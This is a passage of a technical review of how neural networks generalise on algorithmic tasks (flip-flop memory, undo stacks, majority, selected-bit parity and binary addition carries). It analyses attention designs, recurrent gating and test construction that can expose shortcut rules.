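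With m at that limit, each step of distance halves a bit's weight, so an ignored bit next to the read has a large advantage over a written bit further back. To cancel this advantage, the head has to suppress ignored bits by a factor of about 1,000 if the last write is 10 instructions back, and about 10³⁰ if it is 100 back. The average distance in training strings is 10, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn such extreme suppression. A smaller penalty would make distant writes easier to find, but in dense strings older writes could together outweigh the newest one.

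### The wrong write

Sharper attention removes the dilution but can select the wrong position. Writes of the same bit differ only in position, so the network must use position to pick out the latest. Liu and colleagues analysed this for a one-layer network whose position signal grows linearly along the string. The attention score from position i to position j then includes a term a × i × j, where a depends on the learned weights.

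They showed that a must be exactly zero for the network to be right at every length. Suppose a is positive and the only write is at the very start. For a read at position T, the term is aT for the write and aT² for the last position. In a long enough string, T² outgrows everything else in the scores, and the network attends to a recent, irrelevant symbol. If a is negative, and there is one write at the start and another just before the end, the same term makes the network attend more to the older write. Training can bring a close to zero but is unlikely to make it exactly zero.

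This argument is about length and covers only a very simple network, so it supports the explanation but does not prove it for the six-layer baseline. Experiments on small networks do show similar behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained a one-layer network on strings of 500 symbols in a simplified version of the task, then gave it a string of 834 symbols with two writes. At first its attention was on the correct write, but later in the string it drifted almost entirely to symbols that carried no information. Another network, trained with the penalty for spread-out attention, kept its attention on an early write and ignored a later one.

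### Position signals and the two tests

Later work supports the idea that sparse and dense strings make opposite demands on attention. In *TRA*, Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained four-layer transformers that differed mainly in how attention accounts for position. All nine designs scored 100% on ordinary flip-flop strings. The table shows the percentage of sparse and dense strings on which they got every read right, averaged over four runs.

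| How attention handles position | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| No position signal | 99.97% | 0.15% |
| Learned absolute positions | 90.6% | 27.4% |
| Learned relative positions | 70.5% | 41.2% |
| Randomly chosen position labels | 86.9% | 12.6% |
| Rotary positions | 72.8% | 100% |
| Differential transformer (rotary, with noise reduction) | 77.8% | 100% |
| Forgetting transformer (learned decay with distance) | 93.4% | 100% |
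| Contextual position encoding | 95.1% | 100% |
| Threshold relative attention | 100% | 100% |

A network without a position signal has no direct way to prefer recent writes. It was nearly perfect on strings with three or four writes and failed on strings with 115. Rotary positions, the usual choice in current language models, gave the opposite result. An experimenter who ran only one of the two tests would rank these designs in the wrong order.

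The scores in the two columns can't be compared directly, because a dense string has about 115 reads and a sparse one has between three and four. If errors were independent, a score of 0.15% on whole dense strings would mean that about 94.5% of reads were correct, which is no better than repeating the latest bit. A score of 72.8% on whole sparse strings would mean that about 91% of reads were correct. Results also varied widely between runs. For learned relative positions, the standard deviation on dense strings was 47 percentage points around a mean of 41%, so some runs must have been nearly perfect and others nearly always wrong.

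### Counting distance only among relevant symbols

Threshold relative attention, which Opper and colleagues propose, changes how attention measures distance. It first removes every position with a negative attention score. It then numbers the remaining positions backwards from the current one and multiplies the weight of the k-th by δᵏ, where δ is a learned number between 0 and 1.

If only written bits pass the first step and their scores are equal, the latest write is always number 1, whether it is two instructions back or 200. Its share of the total weight is at least 1 − δ, however many older writes there are, so any δ below 1/2 gives the right answer on every string. Changing the ignore probability no longer changes the distance that the network relies on. This design therefore avoids the trade-off between the two tests that the invented head faced because of its fixed penalty.

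The perfect scores overturn the conclusion that only recurrence or wider training data can remove the errors. The network has no recurrent state, and Opper and colleagues trained it on ordinary strings alone. They also got perfect results from a version with two layers and one attention head. But the evidence is weaker than for the LSTM, which passed 100 times. Four successful runs out of four are compatible with a design that fails in up to half of all runs.

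The design also does not solve every task of this kind. Opper and colleagues trained networks to output the symbol just before or just after the first or last occurrence of a trigger symbol. The training sequences had up to 50 symbols, and the test sequences had 51 to 500. Threshold relative attention was almost perfect for the last occurrence, but it scored 95.6% for the symbol after the first occurrence, where contextual position encoding scored 100%.

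### Erasing older writes

*PaTH Attention* (2025) describes a different change, in which the symbols between two positions affect the score between them. In ordinary attention, the score depends on two lists of numbers, a key at the earlier position and a query at the later one. PaTH computes a matrix for each symbol in between, multiplies these matrices together, and places the product between the key and the query. Each matrix has the form I − βwwᵀ, where the network computes the direction w and the strength β from the symbol. When β = 1, the matrix erases the part of the key along w.

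For the flip-flop, a network can make each new write erase the keys of all earlier writes, while ignores leave them intact. Only the latest write then has a score above zero, and it keeps that score over any distance. *PaTH Attention* includes a proof that two layers are enough for this. The trained networks in the experiments had only one layer and two attention heads, and these were their error rates per read:

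| | Ordinary | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary positions | 6.9% | 40.3% | 0.01% |
| Stick-breaking attention | 9.6% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Forgetting transformer | 8.3% | 36.3% | 0% |
| PaTH | 0% | 0.0001% | 0% |
| Calculated: sees only the last nine instructions | 6.5% | 40.6% | Almost 0% |

The last row gives the expected errors of the short-memory network described earlier, with n = 9, on strings of the standard length, and is not from the experiment. It matches the rotary network's errors very closely, so a short memory would explain them almost completely, although it could not explain the errors of the six-layer transformers.

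Three designs had not learned the task even at the training frequency, so the comparison does not show that changing the frequencies made them fail. One layer may be too few for them, because an ordinary transformer needs a first layer to attach each bit to its instruction. PaTH computes w from three neighbouring symbols at once, which may let it do this within its single layer and may explain part of its advantage.

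PaTH's result is close to a second counterexample. It made only one error in a million sparse reads, but Liu and colleagues would still count that as a failure. Its running product of matrices also has much in common with a recurrent network, as the PaTH paper points out, so it is a less clear example of success without recurrence than threshold relative attention is.

### Giving irrelevant symbols no weight at all

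Dilution happens because softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replace it with a function called α-entmax. For a position with score z, the weight is

[(α − 1)z − τ]₊ to the power 1/(α − 1),

where [ ]₊ turns negative values into zero and τ is a threshold that makes the weights add up to 1. With softmax, every added symbol takes some weight from all the others. With α-entmax and α greater than 1, an added symbol whose score is low enough takes none.

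Vasylenko and colleagues tested this on longer inputs, not on changed frequencies. In one task, networks trained on inputs of 64 symbols had to look up the values of several keys. At 256 times that length, softmax scored 80.2% and α-entmax 66.8%. A version of α-entmax that learned to rescale its attention scores as the input grew reached 99.0%. At 1,024 times the training length, this version still reached 95.3%, while softmax fell to 3.0%.

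Exact zeros are thus useful only if they fall on the right positions. Vasylenko and colleagues note that combining a distance penalty with α-entmax creates a cutoff beyond which positions get zero weight. On a sparse flip-flop string, a head with such a cutoff would do worse than softmax if the last write lay beyond the cutoff. They therefore apply the penalty in only half of the attention heads and leave the other half without position signals. Threshold relative attention avoids the problem by removing irrelevant positions before taking distance into account.

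### Recurrence without gates

Not every recurrent network passes the sparse test. Torchet, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *mGRADE*, compared three small networks on it after training on ordinary strings. Their own design, mGRADE, updates its state by

hₜ = (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁ + zₜcₜ,

where cₜ is the new content and the gate zₜ, a number between 0 and 1, depends on recent symbols. A gate near 1 replaces the old state with the new content, and a gate near 0 keeps the old state. The design got 99.6% of sparse reads right. A linear recurrent unit, which belongs to a family of recurrent networks called state-space models, scored 88.5%. Its state fades at fixed rates whatever the input is. A convolutional network, which has no recurrent state and combines inputs from a limited stretch of the string, scored 60.6%.

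Fixed fading leads to the same dilemma as the fixed distance penalty in attention. If a memory fades at a single rate, fast enough for the latest write to outweigh all older ones, it loses that write over a long gap. A network can combine several rates, which may be why this one did much better than chance. A gate avoids the dilemma because it can stay closed during ignores and open at a write.

The convolutional network scored close to the 60.3% that a network would get if it saw only the last ten instructions and otherwise guessed. Torchet and colleagues did not report a dense test, on which such a network would score almost perfectly.

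They also proved that a single mGRADE layer can represent the task at any length. The trained model still got about one read in 250 wrong, which is another case of training falling short of what a network can represent. The LSTM, which has a gated state of the same general kind, made no errors, so a recurrent design makes a perfect score possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Undoing a write

A gated recurrent network can still learn too narrow a rule if the memory task is harder. *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (Zhou, 2026) added an instruction that cancels the latest write and restores the previous bit. After write 1, write 0, undo, the stored bit is 1 again. The network therefore has to keep a stack, a list of written bits from which each undo removes the last one.

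Zhou trained small versions of Mamba-2, a state-space model with input-dependent gates, on strings of up to 50 symbols. Ignores made up 80% of the instructions, reads 10%, and writes and undos 5% each. The two-layer network got every read right in 98.55% of ordinary strings. Zhou then tested it on strings no longer than those in training, each with eleven writes in a row, then ten undos in a row, some ignores and a final read. Accuracy dropped to 41.10%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

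Zhou's explanation is that the network had learned to toggle, inverting the current bit at every undo instead of retrieving the earlier one. This would look correct whenever the two latest written bits differ.

However, a network that only toggles would score 50%, not 41.10%, if the written bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Call the written bits b₁ to b₁₁. After ten undos only b₁ is left, so b₁ is the right answer. The toggling network starts from b₁₁ and inverts it ten times, which gives b₁₁ again, and b₁₁ equals b₁ half the time.

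The result depends on how Zhou drew the written bits, and the paper gives only the order of the instructions. Several natural methods still do not lead to 41%:

- If ones are more common than zeros, or the reverse, two independent bits match more than half the time.
- If each bit differs from the previous one with some fixed probability q, then b₁₁ matches b₁ with probability (1 + (1 − 2q)¹⁰)/2, which is never below 50% because the power is even.
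- If every string has five bits of one kind and six of the other in random order, the match rate is 45%.

Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Zhou ran further tests on 552 strings that the network had answered correctly. If those 552 are the 41.10%, the full set had about 1,343 strings, so the standard error around 50% would be about 1.4 percentage points.

If the bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, any rule that ignores b₁ must score 50% on average, because the other ten bits contain no information about the answer. To score 41%, the network would have to keep some trace of b₁ and tend to answer with its opposite.

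The further tests fit this better than they fit pure toggling. Zhou changed bits in the 552 strings and measured the effect on the network's answers. Changing bits that the undos had already cancelled should make no difference to a network with a working stack, but it affected the answer in 38.04% of the strings. A network that purely toggled would respond every time the last written bit changed. A second measure, meant to detect when the network had lost access to the older bits, gave only 2.17%. Zhou concludes that the network stores the history but does not retrieve it properly. That seems reasonable, but it means the toggling rule describes at most some of the network's behaviour. Both figures come only from strings the network answered correctly, although the wrong answers are what need explaining.

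The account of how toggling arose has a similar gap. Zhou argues that most undos in training were isolated, and that inverting the bit then worked as well as retrieving the earlier one. If the bits were independent, the two methods would agree only half the time after a single undo, so toggling would do no better than guessing in training. If successive bits usually differed in training, toggling would have beaten guessing there, but it would also have scored above 50% on test strings drawn in the same way.

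A simpler possible explanation is that the stack was deeper in testing than in training. With only 5% writes, training strings would rarely have had more than a few bits on the stack, while the test strings had eleven. A network that had learned to handle only two or three levels reliably would do well in training and fail here, as a parity network fails at unfamiliar counts. Zhou trained each network only once and did not include a transformer for comparison, so it is unclear how typical the result is.

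Varying the number of undos from one to ten would help separate these explanations by showing whether accuracy drops at a particular depth. Sorting the existing strings by whether b₁ equals b₁₁ would also help. It would test toggling directly, since a toggling network should be right on exactly the strings where they match.

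## Majority, parity of selected bits, and addition: where changing bit frequency misleads

Changing p exposes a network that computes parity by counting, because it changes the number of ones and the network fails on unfamiliar counts. On other tasks, a different property of the input separates the correct rule from shortcuts, so moving from p = 0.5 to p = 0.1 can make the test easier or remove the strings that would reveal a shortcut. The test should shift that property instead: the margin between ones and zeros for majority, the values at particular positions for parity of selected bits, and the distance a carry travels for addition.

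### Majority

In the majority task, the model must decide whether more than half of the bits are ones. With 41 bits there are no ties, and the closest cases have 20 or 21 ones. As p moves away from 0.5 in either direction, typical strings get further from these close cases, so almost any rough estimate of the share of ones gives the right answer.

Suppose a network reads only five of the 41 bits and answers with the majority of those five. At p = 0.5, zeros and ones are interchangeable, so we only need to consider the strings on which the network answers 1. Its five bits then contain three, four or five ones, with probabilities 10/16, 5/16 and 1/16. For the correct answer to be 1 too, the other 36 bits must contain at least 18, 17 or 16 ones respectively, which happens with probability 0.566, 0.691 and 0.797. The weighted average of these gives the network an accuracy of 62.0%.

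| Bit frequency p | Majority of five bits | Always answering 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.0% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 69.7% | 90.3% |
| 0.3 | 83.7% | 99.6% |
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 99.999% |
| 0.1 | 99.1% | Almost 100% |

In a frequency sweep, this network's accuracy would rise as the test moved further from the training distribution, so an experimenter might conclude that the network generalises very well. At p = 0.1 it errs only when three or more of its five bits are ones, which happens in 0.9% of strings, and a network that ignores its input errs even less often.

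The better test is a fixed-count test in which half the strings have 20 ones and half have 21. The five-bit rule scores 52.4% on these near-ties, close to guessing. Near-ties also reveal subtler faults. A network that ignores two of the 41 bits can be wrong only when the margin is one bit and both ignored bits are on the winning side. Its accuracy is 93.7% at p = 0.5 and 74.4% on near-ties, while at p = 0.1 it makes about one error in 12 billion strings.

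At p = 0.5, about a quarter of random strings are near-ties, and flipping any one bit in the others leaves the answer unchanged. Kövér and colleagues note that majority has exponentially many such insensitive inputs, which is why their theorem about parity does not extend to it. They find that transformers learn majority reliably, but *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (2025) proves lower bounds on the error of a simplified transformer that learns majority by gradient descent. A network could score well on average while making many mistakes on inputs close to a tie, so a good average score doesn't settle how much weight to give these bounds.

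### An evolved shortcut for majority

A lenient choice of strings had this effect in 1990s work by Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, described in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, that all update at once by the same rule. Here the rule used only the cell's own value and those of the three neighbours on each side. The row had 149 cells, and the task was to turn them all to whichever value was more common at the start.

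The researchers searched for rules with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates in each generation and recombines them. To speed up the search, they drew each starting row's share of ones uniformly between 0 and 1. For the final test, they generated the rows with fair coin flips. About two thirds of fair-coin rows have between 69 and 80 ones, compared with about 8% of the rows used in the search, so the test rows were usually much closer to the boundary between mostly ones and mostly zeros.

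In 280 of 300 runs, the search ended with a shortcut. One typical rule looked for a block of about eight adjacent zeros and expanded it until zeros filled the row. If the row had no such block, the rule turned every cell to 1. Such rules scored about 90% in the search and about 60% on fair-coin rows.

A rough calculation explains the gap. A block of at least eight zeros appears in about 92% of rows when 30% of the cells are ones, but in fewer than 1% when 70% are ones, so at those frequencies the block is an excellent clue to the majority. In fair-coin rows it appears about a quarter of the time, almost regardless of which value has the narrow majority. Only nine runs produced a more general method, in which boundaries between regions of ones and zeros moved and collided so that larger regions displaced smaller ones. The researchers describe two rules of this kind in detail, and both scored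 about 77% on fair-coin rows.

Near-ties matter in the same way when a network compares numbers. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained small transformers to sort four numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 9,999. The network sorted new examples of that kind perfectly. But when the numbers shared their first three digits, so that the order depended on the last one, its accuracy on that digit stalled at around 70%. Two numbers drawn uniformly from this range have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing their first three digits.

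### Parity of selected bits

In this task the answer is the parity of a fixed subset of positions, and the network has to learn which positions count. A natural fault is to read the wrong subset. Any position that belongs to both the true subset and the network's subset affects both answers equally and cancels out. If d positions belong to exactly one of the two subsets, the answers agree when those d bits contain an even number of ones. The formula from the discussion of guessing baselines then gives the chance of agreement, with d in place of the string length:

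(1 + (1 − 2p)ᵈ) / 2.

| Positions in exactly one subset, d | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 76% | 24% |
| 4 | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 50% | 55% | 55% |

A network that reads one wrong position in place of a right one has d = 2. It scores 50% on uniform strings (p = 0.5) but fairly well at p = 0.1. Uniform strings are therefore the strictest general test, because any wrong subset scores 50% on them, however close it is to the right one. High p is useful only because a score far below 50% there means that d is odd.

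Training on skewed strings helps the network find the selected bits, but it also rewards rules that are not parity. At p = 0.5, no single bit carries any information about the answer, so gradient descent has very little to start from. At p = 0.1, every selected bit is correlated with the answer, and no other bit is. With three selected bits, each correlation is about 0.45.

For example, a network could answer "odd" whenever at least one of the three selected bits is a 1. This rule is wrong only when exactly two of them are 1s. At p = 0.1 that happens in 2.7% of strings, so the network scores 97.3%. At p = 0.5 it happens in 37.5% of strings, so the network scores 62.5%. Skewed strings therefore hide the fault and uniform strings reveal it, which is the reverse of what happened in the full-parity experiments.

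Flipping bits one at a time is more informative than either kind of average. The experimenter starts from a uniformly random string, flips each bit in turn, and records whether the network's answer changes. If the network computes the parity of some subset, its answer changes for exactly the bits in that subset, so one 40-bit string and its 40 single-bit variants identify the whole subset. The network may not compute an exact parity, so the experimenter repeats the test on many strings. If the network has learned the task, its answer should change every time a selected bit is flipped and never when another bit is.

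### When the training data are skewed

Yin, Banerjee and Singh (2025), in *Data Shifts Hurt CoT*, shifted the training data and kept the test data uniform. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for using a scratchpad.) Their strings had 128 bits, 64 of which determined the parity. They wrote each bit as +1 or −1, so the parity was the product of the 64 relevant bits. With probability ρ, a training string was uniformly random. Otherwise, the relevant bits were all +1 or all −1, with equal probability, and the remaining bits were random.

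Under this scheme, each bit is +1 half the time for every value of ρ. Checking only the bit frequency of the training data would therefore not reveal the shift, which changes only how the relevant bits depend on each other.

The network wrote out the 63 steps of the tree solution for 64 bits, and during training it received the correct value at every step. Kim and Suzuki had introduced this training method for transformers and proved that it can learn parity in a single update on uniform data. The network has to learn which two earlier values to multiply at each step.

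Yin and colleagues proved that any ρ below 1 makes this harder. In each step, the training signal that separates a correct input from a wrong one at the same level of the tree is proportional to ρ, so at ρ = 0 it vanishes and training always fails. They call this paradoxical because making all the relevant bits equal reveals their positions as clearly as possible.

The training data partly explain the paradox. If all 64 relevant bits are equal, the product of any two is +1, and so is every value in the tree. Every pairing of relevant bits fits the training data, as does always answering +1, so no learner could work out the tree from that data.

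The uniform test was necessary because, at intermediate values of ρ, a network can score well on the training distribution without learning the parity. Always answering +1 is right on a fraction 1 − ρ/2 of strings from that distribution, or 87.5% at ρ = 0.25. A network that leaves out two of the relevant bits has the same accuracy, since those two bits cancel whenever all the relevant bits are equal. Both score 50% on uniform strings. Yin and colleagues similarly justify their choice by arguing that a network that has found the right positions should do well on uniform strings however it was trained.

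Their experiments tested five values of ρ (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), each with seven patterns of deliberately corrupted intermediate labels. They trained a one-layer transformer for 5,000 passes and repeated the experiments five times. Uniform training gave a lower test loss than any shifted training, except where 40% of the labels for the first two steps were wrong. Loss is a weaker measure than accuracy, but the theory and the experiments agree on the direction of the effect.

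Yin and colleagues also proved that a one-layer transformer without steps can learn from the skewed data in one update. This result is weak support for the broader claim that writing out steps is worse than answering directly, because the two networks had different amounts to learn. The network without steps was given a cosine function that already converts the average of the relevant bits into their parity, so it only had to find the relevant positions, while the step-by-step network also had to find the pairing.

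### Carries in binary addition

When two binary numbers are added column by column, two ones produce a carry, two zeros stop any incoming carry, and a one with a zero passes an incoming carry on. If each bit is 1 with probability p, these cases have probabilities p², (1 − p)² and 2p(1 − p), respectively. *Rational Transductors* (2026) describes the same three cases for decimal addition, where a column produces a carry if its digits sum to more than 9, passes one on if they sum to exactly 9, and stops one if they sum to less.

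Addition is difficult when a column has exactly one 1, because the column passes on any carry it receives and the network must look further to the right. The probability of such a column, 2p(1 − p), peaks at 50% when p = 0.5 and falls to 18% at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. Skewing the bits in either direction therefore shortens the chains of columns that pass carries on. A high p produces more carries, but most columns then produce their own.

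A shortcut with a limited view shows how much this matters. Suppose that, for each digit of the sum, a network looks at the j columns to the right. If any of them produces or stops a carry, it works out the incoming carry correctly. If all j pass carries on, it guesses whichever value is more common. Far from the right-hand end, a column receives a carry with probability

c = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²),

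which is 50% at p = 0.5 and 1.2% at p = 0.1. The error rate per digit is (2p(1 − p))ʲ multiplied by the smaller of c and 1 − c.

| Columns the network looks at | Errors per digit, p = 0.5 | Errors per digit, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 0.00000004% |

Even the simplest version, which uses a single column, gets 99.8% of digits right at p = 0.1. The ten-column version is hard to detect at any bit frequency. At p = 0.5, it gets at most 1.5% of sums of two 40-bit numbers wrong.

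To build a long chain, the experimenter has to choose the two numbers together. One way is to draw the first number at random and make the second its complement, with a 0 wherever the first has a 1 and the reverse. Every column then passes carries on. Setting the last column to two ones sends a carry through the entire sum, and setting it to two zeros sends none:

- 10111 + 01001 = 100000
- 10110 + 01000 = 011110

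The two sums have the same digits in every column except the last, but all the higher digits of their answers differ. A network that cannot use the last column gives the same high digits for both sums, so it gets at least one wrong. As in the experiments of Yin and colleagues, each bit is still 1 about half the time, and only the relation between bits has changed.

Researchers often use 11…1 + 1 instead, which also has a full-length chain. But one number is all ones and the other nearly all zeros, so a model could fail because of the unusual bit frequencies or pass by recognising this one pattern. Random complements avoid both problems.

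### The Neural GPU in 2016

The Neural GPU, a network from 2015, applies the same small set of layers once for each symbol in its input. It attracted attention because it could add long numbers after learning addition on much shorter ones. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) found that their trained networks got more than 99% of random test sums right, even though these were far longer than the sums in training and one wrong digit in a 100-digit number counted as an error.

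The same networks typically failed in binary when a carry had to travel more than about 20 places. On random binary numbers, the chance that a given carry travels k places is 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million for k = 20, so neither training nor testing on random numbers would reveal the fault. In decimal the chance is 10⁻ᵏ, and most networks became unreliable after about six places.

Price and colleagues then trained 1,121 copies of the decimal network with different seeds and recorded the chain length at which each began to fail more than half the time. That length was between seven and nine for 94% of the copies, at least 33 for another 5.5%, and 112 for the best one. Only about one in 240,000 random sums of two 100-digit numbers contains a carry that travels seven places, so the typical copy and the best one would have scored almost the same on a held-out test.

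Adding long chains to the training data did not teach the networks a rule that works at every distance. The training numbers had 20 digits, so their chains could not exceed 20, and the networks learned to handle chains of 20 but not of 30.

### Carry chains in language models

Language models usually write a sum from left to right, so they have to produce the first digit before they have computed any of the carries. In 147 + 255, the units add to 12 and carry 1 into the tens. That carry raises 4 + 5 from 9 to 10, which carries 1 into the hundreds, so the hundreds digit depends on the units.

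Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that language models look only one column ahead and guess when that column sums to 9. They tested this with five sets of 100 three-digit sums. The table shows how often Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time, got the first digit right.

| Type of sum | Example | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
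| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens produce a carry | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens sum to 9 and a carry arrives | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |
| Tens sum to 9 and no carry arrives | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |

The errors occur where the hypothesis predicts, but the error rates fit it less well. A model that used no digits beyond the tens column would average 50% over the last two rows, because any bias towards carrying would raise accuracy on one row and lower it equally on the other. Mistral averages 74% and Gemma about 84%, so both must use some information from the units.

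Baeumel and colleagues also report that the hypothesis predicts an overall accuracy of 97.4% on the first digit, close to what they measured. That figure is correct only if the 19 possible sums of two digits are equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum and occurs 10% of the time, so the prediction should be 95%. Mistral's accuracy without a worked example in the prompt is close to this, at 94.6%, but Gemma's is higher, at 97.1%. It is more accurate to say that these models mostly look one column ahead than that they are strictly limited to one.

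Llama-3-8B writes three digits at once and handled all five sets almost perfectly. Testing it only on three-digit sums would have missed the weakness. It reappeared with six-digit numbers, which the model has to write in two pieces. Accuracy on the last digit of the first piece dropped sharply when a carry had to pass through a column beyond that piece.

Larger models make related mistakes. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked leading models of 2025 to add two random numbers of 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. They defined a close-carry error as carrying when a column's total is 9 or failing to carry when it is 10, and a misalignment error as shifting one number sideways before adding. These two types account for 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those of GPT-5 and 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while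 most of the other two models' errors were misalignments, which are unrelated to carry chains.

The close-carry errors looked independent. Each borderline column seemed to have the same small error probability e, so a model would get a sum with m such columns right with probability (1 − e)ᵐ. Testing on complementary numbers could check this further. In random decimal sums about 19% of columns are borderline, so a 50-digit sum has nine or ten. With e = 1%, a model would get about 91% of these sums right. If a carry runs the full length, all 50 columns are borderline and accuracy would drop to about 61%. If errors are independent, accuracy should decline gradually as carry chains lengthen, whereas a model with a limited view should do well up to some length and then fail abruptly, as the Neural GPUs did.

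### Networks that handle long chains

Accuracy on sums with long carry chains depends heavily on the order in which a network writes the digits of its answer. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) tested transformers trained first on numbers of up to ten digits and then on their own answers to sums of up to 19 digits. The test set had at least 500 sums for each maximum carry-chain length. Transformers that wrote the lowest digit first were nearly perfect at every chain length, while the accuracy of those that wrote the highest digit first fell to 80% when a carry crossed 20 places. Starting from the lowest digit lets a network compute each carry before it needs the next one, much as a scratchpad does for the intermediate steps of parity.

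A model can also pass because the test numbers are short. Zhao and colleagues tested their small transformers on sums with difficult carries, using numbers of at most three digits. Accuracy was 99.99% with two numbers, 99.48% with three and 95.17% with four. In a million random sums of two such numbers, about 4,500 have a carry that starts in the units and passes through both remaining columns. Since even the longest possible chain is not rare, good accuracy on these sums is weak evidence of a general rule.

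*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) gives stronger evidence. Its 99-parameter network, trained on 16-bit sums, scored 100% on random inputs and on 11…1 + 1 at every length tested. The number of steps it needed for 11…1 + 1 grew in proportion to the length, as it should if the carry moves along the row at a steady speed.

*NCPU* (2026) directly checks the mechanism in a trained binary adder that settles on its answer over many time steps. Output bits that received no carry settled within six to nine steps, while those at the end of an eight-bit carry chain took 33 to 35. The researchers also switched off one internal channel. In one 8-bit network, 90% of the sums without carries stayed correct, but only 18% of those with a carry chain of three or more bits did. In another, the figures were 90% and 0%. The 90% is approximate because only ten of the test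 sums had no carry, but the difference is large enough to show that the channel is mainly used for carries.

### Checking the test before training

An experimenter can sometimes replace the hand-built control networks described earlier with two short programs, one for the correct rule and one for the suspected shortcut, and count how often they disagree on the proposed test strings. If they disagree on a fraction q of the strings, a test needs about 3/q strings for a 95% chance of including at least one disagreement. For the majority rule that ignores two bits, that means about 50 strings at p = 0.5, or a dozen near-ties. For the ten-column shortcut on 40-bit sums, it means a few hundred at p = 0.5, over 200 million at p = 0.1, or a single complementary pair.

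This calculation covers only the shortcuts on the list, and a test that detects one of them may miss another. Near-ties all have ordinary numbers of ones, so they would not expose a network that computes majority well around 20 ones but gives wrong answers when there are only two. The Neural GPU had a similar fault in multiplication. Networks that were almost always right on random 100-digit numbers often failed on single digits with 99 zeros in front, and one failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs. Very sparse inputs revealed this fault, although they are useless for testing long carries. A frequency sweep is therefore worth running on these tasks alongside the targeted test.

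When a test input differs from the training data in several ways, testing the differences in order helps show which one causes a failure. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) describes such a sequence for small transformers trained on two-digit sums. The first new set contains the same small numbers written in a three-digit layout. Next come true three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds, such as 241 + 320, then sums with that carry, such as 289 + 173, and finally sums that carry into a new thousands digit. If a network fails on the first set, it has a problem with the layout, so its later errors are not evidence that it has trouble with carries.

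## Deciding what a failure or a pass shows

A parity network that scores 99.9% at p = 0.5 and 52% at p = 0.1 has failed the test, but the two scores do not show why. The scoring may be misleading, the training run may be unusual, or the network may have a real fault in its count, its use of position or its attention. It makes sense to start with the explanations that are easiest to check, because some of the others require new training runs.

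### Misleading scores and unlucky seeds

Changing p, the frequency of ones, can make one answer more common, and accuracy then changes even if the network is no better or worse at the task. The experimenter can check for this without new strings by rescoring the existing answers on a subset with equal numbers of odd and even cases at every position. On that subset, a guess based on position alone scores 50% whatever p is.

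A network may also fail because its cut-off is wrong, even though its scores still separate odd strings from even ones. It answers "odd" when a string's score passes the cut-off. Unfamiliar inputs can lower all the scores, so that it always answers "even" although odd strings still score higher. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) detects this because it measures the chance that a random odd string scores higher than a random even one. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores carry no information about parity, and 1 means perfect separation. The LaMDA models' fixed answers outside the training range could come from either a misplaced cut-off or a complete loss of parity information, and the AUC would show which.

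One failed run is weak evidence about what a type of network can learn. In the parentheses experiment of Li and colleagues, by contrast, none of the 90 one-layer networks learned to check the nesting, so the cause was the design or the training method, not the seed. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made two-layer networks more likely to learn the check and three-layer networks less likely. Comparing seeds is therefore informative only if everything else stays fixed.

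If all seeds score the same at p = 0.5 but only some pass the sweep, the training procedure produces a general rule some of the time.

### Too few examples of a count

If accuracy depends on the exact number of ones, regardless of their arrangement, the most likely fault is that the training data covered some counts poorly. But this is only a correlation, so a stronger check is to change how well the training data covers those counts and see whether accuracy on them changes.

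For example, the experimenter could add 50,000 strings with exactly six ones to the training data and retrain the network with feedback only on the final answer. A network with a lookup table should improve on strings with six ones but not on those with five or seven. It might get worse at five and seven, because a ReLU network tends to extend an answer to neighbouring counts, which need the opposite answer. If the problem was long runs of zeros, training on strings with six ones should help at five and seven as well.

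### Count tied to position

A network with separate table entries for each position may handle a count early in a string and fail on the same count later. Plotting a trained network's accuracy on a grid of running count against position shows whether this happens. Combining test strings with several frequencies of ones fills most of the grid. If the network uses one table for all positions, errors begin at the same count at every position. If the entries are tied to position, the counts it handles correctly form a band around half the position number, and the band widens roughly with the square root of the position.

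Training with random position shifts tests whether the link between the count of ones and position causes the failure. Such shifts helped the transformers of Liu and colleagues on strings with few ones. The shifted and unshifted groups each need several seeds, because retraining changes more than the position numbers.

### The limits of attention

Attention computes averages, and an average can be too coarse to separate neighbouring counts. With equal attention weights, one more 1 in a 40-bit string raises the average by 1/40, whether the count goes from 4 to 5 or from 20 to 21. If a network can separate the common counts, its averages are fine enough to separate the rare counts too, so coarse averages can't explain a failure that appears only when the frequency of ones changes.

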